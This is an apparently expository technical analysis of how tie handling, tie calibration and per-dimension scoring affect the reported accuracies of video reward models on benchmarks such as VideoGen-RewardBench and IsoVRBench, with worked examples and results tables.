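For VideoScore2, the overall figures differ by four points. The same kind of estimate suggests that it gave tied scores to only about 5% of the pairs that people rated as ties in He and colleagues' test, even though they treated scores within 5% of the scale as equal. Leaving out a similar share of the pairs where people had a preference would raise its accuracy from 63.7% to about 67%, close to Li and colleagues' 67.7%. Tie handling could explain most of this difference too.

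The disagreements on text alignment have more than one cause. Liu and colleagues' results imply that people called about 37% of pairs ties on this dimension and chose a winner in the other 63%. The *RewardVerse* team reports that UnifiedReward was right on 56.4% of decided pairs. If the team had counted the model's ties as wrong, the model would have been right on at least 35% of all pairs, but the team reports 30.3%. The team must therefore have dropped the model's ties or given them partial credit, which could explain why the 56.4% is 20 points above He and colleagues' figure.

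The handling of ties can't explain VideoScore2's fall from 60.6% to 49.7%. If a model is right more often than wrong on the pairs where it prefers one video, its accuracy stays above 50% whether ties are dropped or decided at random. Counting ties as wrong could bring it below 50%, but VideoScore2 would then be right on at least 31% of all pairs, slightly more than the 30.1% that *RewardVerse* lists. The two teams probably used different prompts or calculated the scores differently. Their visual-quality figures agree to within 0.1 points for both models, but the later paper may have copied them from the earlier one.

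Tie handling doesn't explain the difference between LiFT's two results on GenAI-Bench either. Liu and colleagues report 58.4% with ties settled by coin flips, while Li and colleagues report 50.7% with ties dropped. Coin flips pull a score towards 50%, so dropping LiFT's ties should have given a figure above 58.4%.

Several other choices can change a score:

- He and colleagues used 25,234 of VideoGen-RewardBench's 26,457 pairs. This seems to matter little, since VideoReward's accuracy was almost the same as on the full set.
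- They also found that VideoScore2 matched people's exact ratings of single clips 44.4% of the time with two frames per second and 40.0% with eight. Frame sampling could plausibly move pairwise accuracy by a few points as well.
- VideoScore2 chooses its words partly at random, so two runs on the same clip can produce different reasoning and different scores.

These differences make it risky to combine figures from separate papers. *MSRL*'s 8B model scores 80.1%, which is 21 points above the score He and colleagues report for UnifiedReward but less than one point above the score *MSRL* reports for it.

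### Choosing a rule

Li and colleagues count a tie as an error because people can see which clip is better and the model has failed to rank them. This makes sense for a reward model used to rank clips or train a generator. When reinforcement learning compares clips within a group, identical scores for all of them provide no signal about which to favour. A model that ties on three-quarters of all pairs would be of limited use for either purpose, even if it is right on 93% of the rest.

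But a tie is less harmful than a confident error. When the model ties, a developer can ask a person to choose or leave the pair out of the training data. Accuracy without ties measures how far the developer can trust the model's remaining choices. It should be reported with the tie rate, because a model that ties on all but the easiest pairs can have high accuracy on the rest.

Giving ties half credit suits a system that must choose one clip and picks at random when the scores are equal. Guessing still scores 50%, which makes this the fairest single figure for comparing models with different tie rates. However, a model that ties on every pair gets the same 50% as one that guesses confidently. Papers could avoid this problem by reporting how many decided pairs the model got right, got wrong and tied on, which would let readers calculate all three accuracies.

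## Accuracy when tied pairs are counted

Ties-excluded accuracy ignores every pair that raters called equal, so a reward model is not penalised for giving the two clips in such a pair very different scores. Ties-included accuracy covers all pairs, and the model must predict whether A is better, B is better, or the clips are tied. This penalises models that predict a preference where raters had none, but the figures are harder to interpret because random scores can reach 34% on one benchmark and 59% on another, depending on how often raters called a tie.

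### Three-way accuracy

Liu and colleagues took their measure from machine translation, where Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, had proposed it:

accuracy = (C + T_hm) / (C + D + T_h + T_m + T_hm)

Each symbol is a number of pairs:

- C (concordant): the raters and the model chose the same clip.
- D (discordant): they chose opposite clips.
- T_h: only the humans called a tie.
- T_m: only the model, or "metric" in translation research, gave a tie.
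- T_hm: both gave a tie.

The numerator counts the right answers and the denominator counts all pairs. Without the two groups of pairs that humans called ties, the formula becomes C / (C + D + T_m), which is ties-excluded accuracy with model ties counted as wrong.

Wang and colleagues label their results "tau" when ties are included and "diff" when ties are excluded. Both are accuracies, although "tau" normally means Kendall's τ, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1.

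### Why translation researchers wanted it

Translation researchers also use automatic metrics in place of human raters, and they check whether a metric orders translations as people do. For years they mostly checked this with versions of Kendall's τ, which compares the number of pairs in the right order with the number in the wrong order.

Ties then became common in both human and metric scores. Expert raters began to count the errors in each translation, so two flawless translations received the same score. In English–German data from the 2022 Workshop on Machine Translation, 53% of pairs had tied human scores, mostly because neither translation had any errors. Some newer metrics also produced many ties. GEMBA-GPT-4, which prompts a language model for a score, gave both translations the same score in 69.6% of these pairs, while Metric-X, which calculates a continuous score, did so in 0.7%.

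None of the existing versions of τ gave a metric credit for correctly predicting a tie. Deutsch and colleagues give an example with six translations that people scored 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and gets only one of the 15 possible pairs wrong. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it gives different scores to the translations in all six pairs that people had tied. Three versions of τ used at the workshop give the first metric 0.78 and the second a perfect 1.0. Three-way accuracy gives the first 93% and the second 60%.

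Some versions of τ were also easy to exploit. They are undefined when a metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score, so researchers left such sentences out of the average. When Deutsch and colleagues rounded Metric-X's scores into a few bands, its average correlation rose sharply because this removed difficult sentences from the test.

### Tie calibration step by step

Under three-way accuracy, a model with continuous scores gets nearly every human tie wrong because it almost never predicts an exact tie. On the English–German data, Metric-X came eleventh of 18 metrics with 32.5%, while a dummy metric that called every pair a tie came fourth with 53.4%.

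Deutsch and colleagues therefore added tie calibration, which treats small score gaps as ties and searches for the best cut-off:

1. For each pair, subtract clip B's score from clip A's.
2. Sort the pairs by the size of this gap, ignoring its sign.
3. Calculate three-way accuracy with only exact ties counted as model ties.
4. Raise the threshold to the next gap on the list, turn every pair with a gap no larger than this into a model tie, and recalculate.
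5. Continue until every pair is a tie, then report the highest accuracy found.

Suppose a reward model scores six pairs, and the raters' labels and the score gaps are A +0.9, A +0.4, B −0.6, B +0.2, tie +0.1 and tie −0.5. A positive gap means the model scored A higher. The model is right on three of the four pairs that raters did not call ties, so its ties-excluded accuracy is 75%. Before calibration it gets both ties wrong, so its three-way accuracy is 50%.

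| Threshold | Pair that becomes a model tie | Effect | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | – | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| 0.1 | Tie, +0.1 | Wrong to right | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| 0.2 | B, +0.2 | Still wrong | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| 0.4 | A, +0.4 | Right to wrong | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| 0.5 | Tie, −0.5 | Wrong to right | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| 0.6 | B, −0.6 | Right to wrong | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| 0.9 | A, +0.9 | Right to wrong | 2 of 6 (33%) |

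The calibrated accuracy is 67%. With a higher threshold, more pairs are counted as ties. This raises accuracy when people also judged the pair a tie, lowers it when the model had picked the video people preferred, and has no effect when the model had picked the other video. Calibration therefore works well only if human ties tend to have smaller score gaps than the pairs the model gets right.

On the English–German data, calibration moved Metric-X from eleventh place to first, with 60.5%. The dummy metric stayed at 53.4% and fell to last.

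The method assumes that a score gap of a given size means the same thing anywhere on the scale. Its ties also don't produce a consistent ranking. With a threshold of 1, a clip scoring 2 ties with clips scoring 1 and 3, but those two clips don't tie with each other.

### The score of a model that knows nothing

Suppose raters call a share p of the pairs ties, and a model's scores are random. At some threshold, the model says "tie" on a share q of the pairs. It is right on a share q of the human ties. On the decided pairs it names a winner in a share 1 − q of cases and is right half the time:

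accuracy = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) / 2

This is a straight line in q, so its highest value is at one end. Always saying "tie" (q = 1) earns p, and never saying it (q = 0) earns (1 − p) / 2. Calibration picks the better of the two:

floor = max(p, (1 − p) / 2)

The two options are equally accurate, at 33%, when humans rate a third of the pairs as ties. If more than a third are ties, a model with no information gets the highest accuracy by calling every pair a tie.

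Liu and colleagues give the expected accuracy of random guessing as max(1/2, p), which can't be right. That formula never gives less than 50%, but in their own results random scores have an accuracy of 33.67% on GenAI-Bench and 41.86% for overall preference on VideoGen-RewardBench. The formula ignores that a guess at the winner can be right only on pairs that aren't tied.

### How many pairs people called ties

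The dataset card for *VideoGen-RewardBench* describes the labels but doesn't give the number of ties. The share of ties can be inferred from the results for random scores, though each result fits two values, one if calibration chose "always tie" and one if it chose "never tie". If it chose "never tie", the share of pairs not labeled as ties is the random scores' accuracy with ties included divided by their accuracy with ties excluded (close to 50%).

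| Label | Random scores, ties included | Tie share if "always tie" | Tie share if "never tie" | Inferred tie share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 41.86% | 42% | 17% | 17% |
| Visual quality | 47.42% | 47% | 5% | 47% |
| Motion quality | 59.07% | 59% | Impossible | 59% |
| Text alignment | 37.25% | 37% | 26% | 26% |

Results for other models show which share is right. A model can always be calibrated to label every pair a tie, so no model should score below the tie share. LiFT scores 39.08% on overall preference and 33.79% on text alignment, which rules out tie shares of 42% and 37%. For visual quality, a tie share of 5% would give VideoReward at least 72% even if it never predicted a tie, because it is right on 75.66% of the pairs that aren't ties. It scores 59.68%, so the share must be 47%.

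The inferred overall share of ties, 17%, can be checked against a count. Li and colleagues list 20,997 decided pairs, and He and colleagues used 25,234 pairs in total, which leaves 16.8% ties. The benchmark's full set of 26,457 pairs would give 20.6%. The 1,223 pairs that He and colleagues did not use may have no usable overall label, although the matching numbers are the only evidence for this. On GenAI-Bench, the same inference method gives 32.4% ties and a direct count gives 32.8%. The shares for visual quality, motion quality and text alignment are still only inferred, but anyone with the label file could check them.

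### Results on VideoGen-RewardBench

Liu and colleagues calibrated each reward model separately for each label. These are their ties-included accuracies, in percent:

| Label | Random | VideoScore | LiFT | VisionReward | VideoReward | VideoReward's lead over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 41.86 | 41.80 | 39.08 | 56.77 | 61.26 | 19.4 |
| Visual quality | 47.42 | 47.41 | 47.53 | 47.43 | 59.68 | 12.3 |
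| Motion quality | 59.07 | 59.05 | 59.04 | 59.03 | 66.03 | 7.0 |
| Text alignment | 37.25 | 37.24 | 33.79 | 46.56 | 53.80 | 16.6 |

On motion quality, VideoScore, LiFT and VisionReward score 59.05%, 59.04% and 59.03%. Labeling every pair a tie would give about the same accuracy. On visual quality, the three models are also within about 0.1 points of the always-tie score. Only VideoReward clearly beats that score on either dimension.

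The always-tie score is hard to beat when most pairs are ties. On motion quality, a model that chose the right clip in every decided pair but never said "tie" would score only 41%. To beat the always-tie score of 59%, a model needs a threshold for the gap between its two scores above which its correct choices outnumber the human ties. VisionReward picks the clip with better motion in about 61% of decided pairs, so its scores contain some information about motion, but a large gap between them doesn't identify the pairs in which people saw a difference.

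Liu and colleagues attribute VisionReward's weak results to its difficulty judging the better image quality and smoother motion of modern clips. The way they used the model may also have contributed, because they compared a single overall score from each of VisionReward and VideoScore with separate labels for visual quality, motion and text. A clip that matched the prompt better could get a much higher overall score even when raters saw no difference in motion.

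VideoReward's ties-included accuracy is highest on motion quality, at 66.03%, but this is also where it improves least on random scores. Its correct choices there outnumber the human ties it missed by 7% of all pairs. On text alignment, its accuracy is 12 points lower, but its lead over random scores is more than twice as large. Ties-included accuracies for different dimensions are therefore misleading without the accuracy of random scores on each dimension.

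Calibration barely improved VideoReward's accuracy on overall preference. Its accuracy with ties excluded is 73.59%, so if it never predicted a tie, its accuracy on all pairs would be about 61.2%. Its calibrated accuracy is 61.26%. Humans rated only 17% of pairs as ties, so even pairs with small score gaps probably included too few ties for a higher threshold to help.

LiFT scores below random on overall preference and text alignment because it ties many pairs, and calibration can add ties but can't remove them. Where human ties are uncommon, these ties lower its accuracy. On text alignment, a tie rate of about two-thirds would explain its score, if LiFT ties equally often on pairs that people tied and pairs where they chose a winner.

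Counting tied pairs changes the ranking on the public leaderboard for *VideoGen-RewardBench*, which lists VideoReward, VisionReward, LiFT, VideoScore and random scores. LiFT is third by average accuracy when ties are excluded, with 55.89%, but last when they are included, with 44.86%. Random scores average 46.40% with ties included, slightly above VideoScore's 46.38%.

On GenAI-Bench, counting ties changes which model is most accurate. VideoReward leads VisionReward by 72.89% to 72.41% when tied pairs are excluded, but VisionReward leads by 51.56% to 49.41% when they are included.

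### Training a reward model on ties

The ordinary Bradley–Terry model has no probability for a tie, so developers who use it usually train only on decided pairs. Nothing then teaches the reward model to give similar scores to clips that people find equally good. Liu and colleagues instead trained VideoReward with a version that Rao and Kupper published in 1967:

P(A preferred) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + θ exp(r_B))

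P(B preferred) = exp(r_B) / (θ exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A preferred) − P(B preferred)

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and θ controls how likely ties are. At θ = 1, ties have zero probability and the formulas reduce to the ordinary model. The paper's formula for A has θ beside the wrong score, which would keep the probability that people prefer A from ever exceeding 1/θ, however high A's score was.

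Liu and colleagues set θ to 5. Two clips with equal scores then have a 67% chance of a tie, and each has about a 17% chance of winning. If clip A scores 1.2 and clip B scores 0.4, A has a 31% chance of winning, B has an 8% chance, and the chance of a tie is 61%. The ordinary model gives A a 69% chance of winning. A win for the higher-scoring clip becomes more likely than a tie only when the gap between the scores exceeds about 1.53.

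When raters call a pair a tie, the training penalty is 0.41 if the model gives both clips the same score and 1.66 if the scores differ by 3, so training pulls the scores together. Liu and colleagues found that, on their validation pairs, the ordinary model often gave tied clips quite different scores, while the version with ties gave most of them nearly equal scores.

They also compared the two training methods on VideoGen-RewardBench, using the same architecture for both:

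| Label | Ordinary, ties included | With ties, ties included | Ordinary, ties excluded | With ties, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 61.22% | 61.50% | 72.58% | 73.39% |
| Visual quality | 52.33% | 60.52% | 77.10% | 76.31% |
| Motion quality | 59.43% | 64.64% | 73.50% | 72.40% |
| Text alignment | 53.06% | 53.55% | 71.62% | 72.12% |

Training on ties raised ties-included accuracy by 8.2 points on visual quality and 5.2 on motion quality, the two dimensions where human raters marked the most ties. It added half a point or less on the other two labels. Ties-excluded accuracy fell by 0.8 points on visual quality and 1.1 on motion quality, so the improvement came from recognising ties rather than from picking the preferred clip more often. The final VideoReward's results differ slightly from these because it also takes its three scores from separate positions in the input.

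On motion, the ordinary model was right on 73.5% of decided pairs, but with ties included it scored less than half a percentage point higher than a program that always predicts a tie. A third version, trained on ratings of single clips, was right on only 65.56% of decided pairs but scored higher with ties included, at 61.16%. Developers who looked only at ties-excluded accuracy would choose the ordinary model for motion, even though the gaps between its scores are a poor guide to whether people can see a difference.

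### Fitting the threshold on the test set

Tie calibration uses the same test labels to choose the threshold and to measure accuracy. Researchers normally avoid this because a setting chosen to suit the test data can make a model look better than it is.

Deutsch and colleagues reply that the purpose is to compare metrics fairly, and that each metric gets the best threshold for the data. They add that translation researchers already optimise some settings on test data. In speech translation, for example, evaluators may split the output into sentences to best fit the reference translation.

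This reply is convincing for a large benchmark, because calibration uses thousands of pairs to set only one number, the threshold. On motion quality in VideoGen-RewardBench, random scores gained only about 0.04 points over the lowest result in the table. The risk is greater with a small test set, where a few pairs can determine the threshold by chance.

A more serious problem is that a good threshold for one dataset may be poor for another. Deutsch and colleagues tested this with BLEURT-20, a translation metric with continuous scores, by choosing its threshold on data from 2021 and applying it to data from 2022, and vice versa. Accuracy changed by only about 2% in relative terms for English–German, but the thresholds transferred badly for Chinese–English. They suspect this was because the share of pairs that humans rated as tied rose from 23% in 2021 to 41% in 2022. With so few ties in 2021,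 predicting one almost never helped, so the best threshold was close to zero.

The inferred tie shares in VideoGen-RewardBench vary even more, from 17% to 59%, so a threshold that suits motion quality would probably be too high for text alignment. Ties-included accuracy is therefore the best a model could do if the right threshold for those clips and that label were already known. A developer with new clips would first need people to label a sample to find that threshold.

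Liu and colleagues could have run a stricter test by choosing the thresholds on their validation pairs and then applying them to VideoGen-RewardBench. This would show how much of VideoReward's 66% accuracy on motion depends on choosing the thresholds with the benchmark's own labels.

### Fixed thresholds

Wu and colleagues apply WorldRewardBench's 0.1 cut-off for human ties to models that score clips separately, instead of fitting a threshold. Their method doesn't use the test labels and would work the same way on new clips.

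However, a fixed threshold suits some models better than others. If a model gives only whole-number ratings, the benchmark's weights make 0.1 the smallest possible nonzero gap between scores, so the rule counts only equal scores as ties. The same rule would add ties for a model with finer scores. For a reward model on a different scale, such as VideoReward, a threshold of 0.1 would have no particular meaning.

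WorldRewardBench also has a different floor, about 45%, which is the score from guessing a winner every time. Always predicting a tie would score about 9%, because people rated only about 9% of the pairs as ties. A score of 55% would be 10 points above the floor on WorldRewardBench but 4 points below the floor for motion quality on VideoGen-RewardBench.

Pairwise models can output "tie" directly, so they need no threshold. Counting ties can still change their ranking. When both models reasoned before answering, Qwen3.5-9B was more accurate than Qwen3.5-27B with ties excluded (74.35% to 73.05%) but slightly less accurate with ties included (67.14% to 67.74%).

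Ties-included figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable, even on the same benchmark. He and colleagues tested two image scorers on VideoGen-RewardBench by averaging their scores over sampled frames. With ties included, ImageReward reached 31.64% on visual quality and DeQA-Score reached 41.07%. Both are below the 47% that calibration would give any model, so He and colleagues apparently didn't calibrate as Liu and colleagues did. DeQA-Score was right on 69.55% of the pairs that weren't tied, so its low ties-included result probably reflects the scoring rule more than how well it rates image quality.

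### Precision and recall

A single accuracy figure can't show whether a model scores well by recognising ties or by choosing the right clips. Deutsch and colleagues suggest reporting precision and recall separately for ties and for pairs with a preferred clip. For ties, for example, precision is the share of pairs the model calls tied that really are tied, and recall is the share of all tied pairs that the model identifies.

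In the six-pair example, thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5 both give 67% accuracy, but the models they produce behave differently:

| Measure | Formula | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision on ties | T_hm / (T_hm + T_m) | 100% | 50% |
| Recall on ties | T_hm / (T_hm + T_h) | 50% | 100% |
| Precision on choices | C / (C + D + T_h) | 60% | 100% |
| Recall on choices | C / (C + D + T_m) | 75% | 50% |

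At a threshold of 0.5, the model predicts a winner in only two pairs, both correctly. This would suit a developer who wants reliable preference pairs for training a generator and can discard the rest. At 0.1, it predicts a winner in five pairs, three of them correctly, which may be better for ranking clips when someone has to pick one. Deutsch and colleagues note that researchers can choose the threshold to suit the use instead of maximising accuracy.

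They give the example of COMET-22, another translation metric. At almost every threshold on the English–German data, it was much better at recognising ties than at ordering the other pairs. The high share of ties helped it, and its overall accuracy didn't show the imbalance.

Liu and colleagues report only the two accuracies, so VideoReward's 66% on motion quality could reflect very different results. It may have chosen the right clip in 10% of all pairs and chosen a clip in another 3% that people had judged to be ties. Up to 77% of its choices would then be right, but it would have chosen the right clip in only about a quarter of the pairs where people had a preference. The figures could also be 25% and 18%, in which case it would have chosen the right clip in about 60% of those pairs, but at most 58% of its choices would be right.

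## Accuracy by quality dimension and accuracy on overall preference

Papers use "accuracy on motion quality" for two different tests. Liu and colleagues compared VideoReward's separate motion score with raters' motion labels, but they compared VisionReward's single general score with the labels for each dimension in turn. Overall accuracy usually comes from comparing a combined score, such as the average of VideoReward's three scores, with raters' judgment of which clip is better overall.

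### Results on VideoGen-RewardBench

These are Liu and colleagues' results on pairs where raters chose a winner, in percent:

| Model | Score compared with each dimension's labels | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | Its own score for that dimension | 75.66 | 74.70 | 72.20 | 73.59 |
| VisionReward | One general score | 59.03 | 60.98 | 61.15 | 67.59 |
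| LiFT | Its own score for that dimension | 55.97 | 54.91 | 55.43 | 57.26 |
| VideoScore | The average of its five scores | 47.72 | 51.09 | 50.34 | 50.22 |

VideoReward leads VisionReward by 16.6 points on visual quality, 13.7 on motion and 11.1 on text alignment, but by only 6.0 on overall preference. Overall preference is the only column in which both models are tested with a score intended for the label, so mismatched scores probably account for part of the larger gaps in the other three.

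When raters find clip A sharper but clip B closer to the prompt, a single overall score can match only one of those two labels. If this kind of disagreement occurred in 30% of pairs, for example, a single score could average at most 85% accuracy over the two labels. Counting such pairs in the label file would show how much this limits accuracy.

VisionReward's general score adds up answers to 64 questions, some of them about movement. A motion score built from those questions alone would have been a fairer test of the model. VideoScore has separate scores for visual quality and text match, but Liu and colleagues used the average of its five scores throughout because it defines its dimensions differently from the benchmark.

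However, VideoScore's average is also no better than guessing on overall preference, so the choice of score doesn't explain its poor results. Having a separate score for each dimension doesn't guarantee accuracy. LiFT has one for each and still does worse than VisionReward on all of them, although its many ties are settled by coin flips, which pull its accuracy towards 50%.

The columns also cover different pairs. Judging by the tie shares inferred earlier, raters chose a winner in about 53% of pairs on visual quality, 41% on motion and 74% on text alignment. Raters may have called the hardest visual comparisons ties, leaving easier pairs in that column, so VideoReward's higher accuracy on visual quality (75.66%) than on text alignment (72.20%) doesn't show that it judges visual quality better.

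### How overall scores are built

Liu and colleagues normalise VideoReward's three scores on their validation set and then take a plain average. The usual way to normalise is to subtract each score's mean and divide by its standard deviation, σ. The means cancel when two clips are compared, which leaves:

overall gap = ⅓ × (visual gap / σ_visual + motion gap / σ_motion + text gap / σ_text)

Dividing each score by its standard deviation stops the score with the widest spread from dominating the average. Suppose clip A leads by 1.0 on visual quality and 0.2 on motion, while clip B leads by 0.8 on text alignment. The raw scores favour A by 0.4. If the standard deviations for visual quality, motion and text alignment are 2, 1 and 0.5 respectively, A's leads become 0.5 and 0.2 and B's becomes 1.6, so the normalised scores favour B.

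Weighting the three scores equally assumes that people care equally about visual quality, motion and text alignment. VideoReward's training data had no overall labels, so its 73.59% overall accuracy depends on that assumption as well as on the scores themselves. Developers can also use different weights. Li and colleagues gave text alignment twice the weight of visual quality or motion when they trained a generator with VideoReward, and the published overall accuracy doesn't apply directly to that combination.

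On GenAI-Bench, VideoReward's "overall" score is its text-alignment score alone. Its accuracy is 72.89%, just ahead of VisionReward (72.41%) and VideoScore (71.69%). Liu and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the three-score average on this benchmark.

Li and colleagues measured VideoReward at 69.9% on the same benchmark, apparently with all three scores. That accuracy would have placed VideoReward third of four in the original comparison. Other settings, such as the reduced resolution that Liu and colleagues used for this benchmark, may account for some of the difference. But the 72.89% figure measures how well a text-alignment score predicts overall votes on older clips, so it isn't evidence that VideoReward's visual and motion scores work on them. A developer with unfamiliar clips would have to decide which scores to leave out before seeing any labels.

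### Results that leave out motion

VideoScore2 and the model in *RewardVerse* have no published motion result on VideoGen-RewardBench. He et al. skipped the motion labels when they tested VideoScore2 because none of the model's three scores corresponds to those labels. They averaged the three scores to predict overall preference.

VideoScore2 counts some aspects of motion as visual quality. Its definition includes smoothness and stable brightness, whereas Liu and colleagues' annotators judged visual quality on "non-dynamic" factors such as clarity and detail. VideoScore2 also drops the earlier VideoScore's rating for amount of motion, which its developers said depends mostly on the prompt. A clean but nearly still clip could therefore score well on VideoScore2's visual quality but lose marks for motion under the benchmark's guidelines. VideoScore2 has 63.08% accuracy on the benchmark's visual-quality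 labels, but its scores and those labels use different definitions of visual quality, and no figure shows whether it prefers the clip with better movement.

*RewardVerse* reports 66.0% accuracy on visual quality and 62.3% on text alignment. Its model writes criteria for a given dimension and prompt, then scores the clip against them. The model learned from only 480 preference pairs, 30 for each of 16 dimensions, and the team doesn't count any of those dimensions as text alignment. It still matches VisionReward on text alignment, which is a good result for so little data. The same method could presumably produce criteria for motion too, and the benchmark has motion labels to test them.

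*RewardVerse* doesn't report accuracy on overall preference, which also affects the comparison. VisionReward trails the new model by 7.0 points on visual quality and 1.2 on text alignment, but its general score does best on overall preference, at 67.59%. *RewardVerse* also labels VideoReward an "oracle upper bound", although other models can score higher. In Li and colleagues' tests, UnifiedReward-2.0 scored 77.5% on overall preference, compared with 73.2% for VideoReward.

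### Whether a dimension label isolates its dimension

Motion quality and text alignment overlap in the annotation guidelines for VideoGen-RewardBench. Motion quality includes how much the subject moves, and text alignment includes whether the subject performs the action in the prompt. If the prompt describes a dog running and the dog barely moves, the clip should lose on both. A reward model could then get the motion label right by checking the action against the prompt, without judging whether the movement looks natural.

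Raters can also let one property affect their judgment of another. In IsoVRBench's check on regenerated motion, raters preferred the original's visual quality in 17 of 20 decided pairs of whole clips, but in none of 17 pairs of single frames. If each whole clip had been equally likely to win, the original would have won at least 17 of the 20 pairs about once in 800 tries.

This small check tested only one kind of change, and Liu and colleagues' annotators had training and written guidelines that might have reduced the effect. The inferred tie shares, from 26% on text alignment to 59% on motion, suggest that those annotators didn't just give the same verdict on every dimension. Even so, a visual-quality label given after watching a whole clip probably reflects more than appearance.

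Reward models can mix dimensions too. If a model calculates all its scores after processing the prompt, the same clip can receive a different visual-quality score when the prompt changes. Liu and colleagues call this "context leakage." They prevented it by taking VideoReward's visual and motion scores from markers placed before the prompt. The network processes its input in order, so those scores can't depend on the prompt.

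The change raised accuracy on motion from 72.40% to 74.70% and lowered it on visual quality from 76.31% to 75.66%. Accuracy on text alignment and overall preference rose by 0.2 points or less. The markers keep the prompt from affecting the visual and motion scores, but the markers for those two scores both come after the whole clip, so good movement can still raise the visual score.

### Results when one property changes

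IsoVRBench avoids much of this overlap by changing only one property of a clip in five of its eight types of pair. Li and colleagues used each model's score for the relevant dimension if it had one, and its general score otherwise. Models with only a general score are at less of a disadvantage here than on VideoGen-RewardBench, because when two clips differ only in motion, there is no difference in sharpness or text match to outweigh it.

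The table gives accuracy in percent, with model ties counted as wrong. "Best reward model" covers the nine specialised models and excludes general vision-language models such as GPT-4.1.

| Change to the second clip | VideoReward | PickScore | GPT-4.1 | Best reward model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames reordered | 60.8 | 45.0 | 58.9 | VideoReward, 60.8 | 100 |
| Frames held, so motion stutters | 71.6 | 54.2 | 64.7 | VideoReward, 71.6 | 93 |
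| Motion regenerated | 84.7 | 68.3 | 57.5 | VideoReward, 84.7 | 100 |
| One prompt attribute changed | 74.1 | 78.0 | 71.4 | UnifiedReward-Flex, 78.9 | 98 |
| Fewer denoising steps | 78.5 | 68.0 | 77.1 | VideoScore v1, 80.5 | 84 |
| Smaller generator, same first frame | 73.6 | 75.0 | 69.6 | VideoScore v1.1, 76.3 | 98 |
| Smaller generator (5B) | 77.9 | 89.6 | 85.5 | PickScore, 89.6 | 98 |
| Smallest generator (1.3B) | 64.9 | 79.4 | 76.0 | UnifiedReward-Flex, 81.6 | 100 |
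| Average | 73.3 | 69.7 | 70.1 | VideoReward, 73.3 | 96.4 |

VideoReward has the best average and leads on all three motion tests, but its accuracy on them ranges from 60.8% to 84.7%. Its 74.70% on VideoGen-RewardBench's motion labels could be an average over a similar range. Its lead over GPT-4.1 on reordered frames is small enough to be due to chance.

The size of each change affects these figures. When Li and colleagues degraded the lower-quality clips less, using 16 denoising steps instead of 8, eight of the nine reward models lost 7.4 to 14.2 points of accuracy. A model's accuracy on two types of pair therefore isn't enough to show which property it judges better. Comparing the models with people helps, though. People found reordered frames easier to judge than reduced denoising steps, but every reward model except LiFT and VideoScore2 was at least 16 points less accurate on reordered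 frames.

Giving the models more frames helped much more with stuttering clips than with reordered ones. VideoReward's accuracy rose by 24.6 points on stuttering clips, to 82.3%, and by 16.9 points on reordered clips, to 66.1%, when it went from four frames to its best frame count. No other model improved substantially on reordered clips, and GPT-4.1 lost 6.6 points. Stuttering shows up as repeated images, but detecting a wrong order requires relating moments that may be seconds apart.

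The regenerated-motion result may overstate how well models judge movement. PickScore scores each frame separately and can't use their order, yet it preferred the original in 68.3% of these pairs, so something in the individual frames must have helped it. The regenerated parts may contain small flaws that people didn't notice, because they were made with 30 denoising steps and the originals with 50. Some of VideoReward's 84.7% could come from the same flaws.

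### Correlations with other benchmarks

Li and colleagues ranked the nine reward models on each published benchmark and on each type of IsoVRBench pair. A rank correlation of +1 means that two tests put the models in the same order, and −1 means that one order is the reverse of the other.

| IsoVRBench test | VideoGen-RewardBench | GenAI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Frames reordered | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Frames held | +0.73 | +0.13 |
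| Motion regenerated | −0.50 | −0.48 |
| One prompt attribute changed | +0.63 | +0.50 |
| Fewer denoising steps | +0.43 | +0.37 |
| Smaller generator, same first frame | −0.20 | +0.27 |
| Smaller generator (5B) | +0.62 | +1.00 |
| Smallest generator (1.3B) | +0.57 | +0.87 |

Correlations between five published benchmarks and the reordered-frames test range from −0.15 to +0.37. The highest is for TemporalBench, which tests whether a model can match a video to a caption that correctly describes what happens over time. None of the five correlations differs significantly from zero, but with nine models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.7 to do so. These benchmarks are poor guides to frame-order accuracy among the models tested, though the results can't rule out a moderate relationship.

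VideoGen-RewardBench's correlation of +0.73 with the held-frames test is an important exception. Models that rank high on this benchmark also tend to detect stuttering, so its rankings contain some information about motion. GenAI-Bench, by contrast, ranks the nine models in exactly the same order as the 5B-generator test, which measures how well they separate a stronger generator from a weaker one.

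Among eleven models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B, PickScore ranks first on the three types of pair made with a smaller generator, with an average accuracy of 81.3%, but eighth on frame order. VideoReward ranks eighth on the smaller-generator pairs, with 72.1%, and first on frame order. Across all eleven models, accuracy on the smaller-generator pairs and accuracy on frame order have an ordinary correlation of +0.79. The correlation falls to +0.40 without LiFT, which ranks last on both even when its ties are left out.

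### From overall accuracy to motion

A reward model can predict people's overall preferences without scoring motion accurately, even if people care about motion. Motion may decide few of those preferences, or the model may be able to predict them in some other way.

Motion often doesn't decide which video raters prefer. By the inferred tie share, they saw no winner on motion in 59% of VideoGen-RewardBench's pairs. In tests by He and colleagues, the image scorer DeQA-Score reached 67.91% accuracy on overall preference by averaging its scores for separate frames. That was slightly more than VisionReward's 67.58% and four points more than VideoScore2. A model can therefore match some specialised video reward models on overall preference without knowing the order of the frames. VideoReward scored about six points higher than DeQA-Score, but better judgment of text alignment could explain some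 or all of that gap, since DeQA-Score was only 53.23% accurate on text alignment.

A stronger generator often makes clips that are sharper, closer to the prompt and smoother, so a reward model can pick the smoother clip based on its sharpness or closeness to the prompt rather than its motion. The reward model may also gain accuracy by recognising which generator made each clip.

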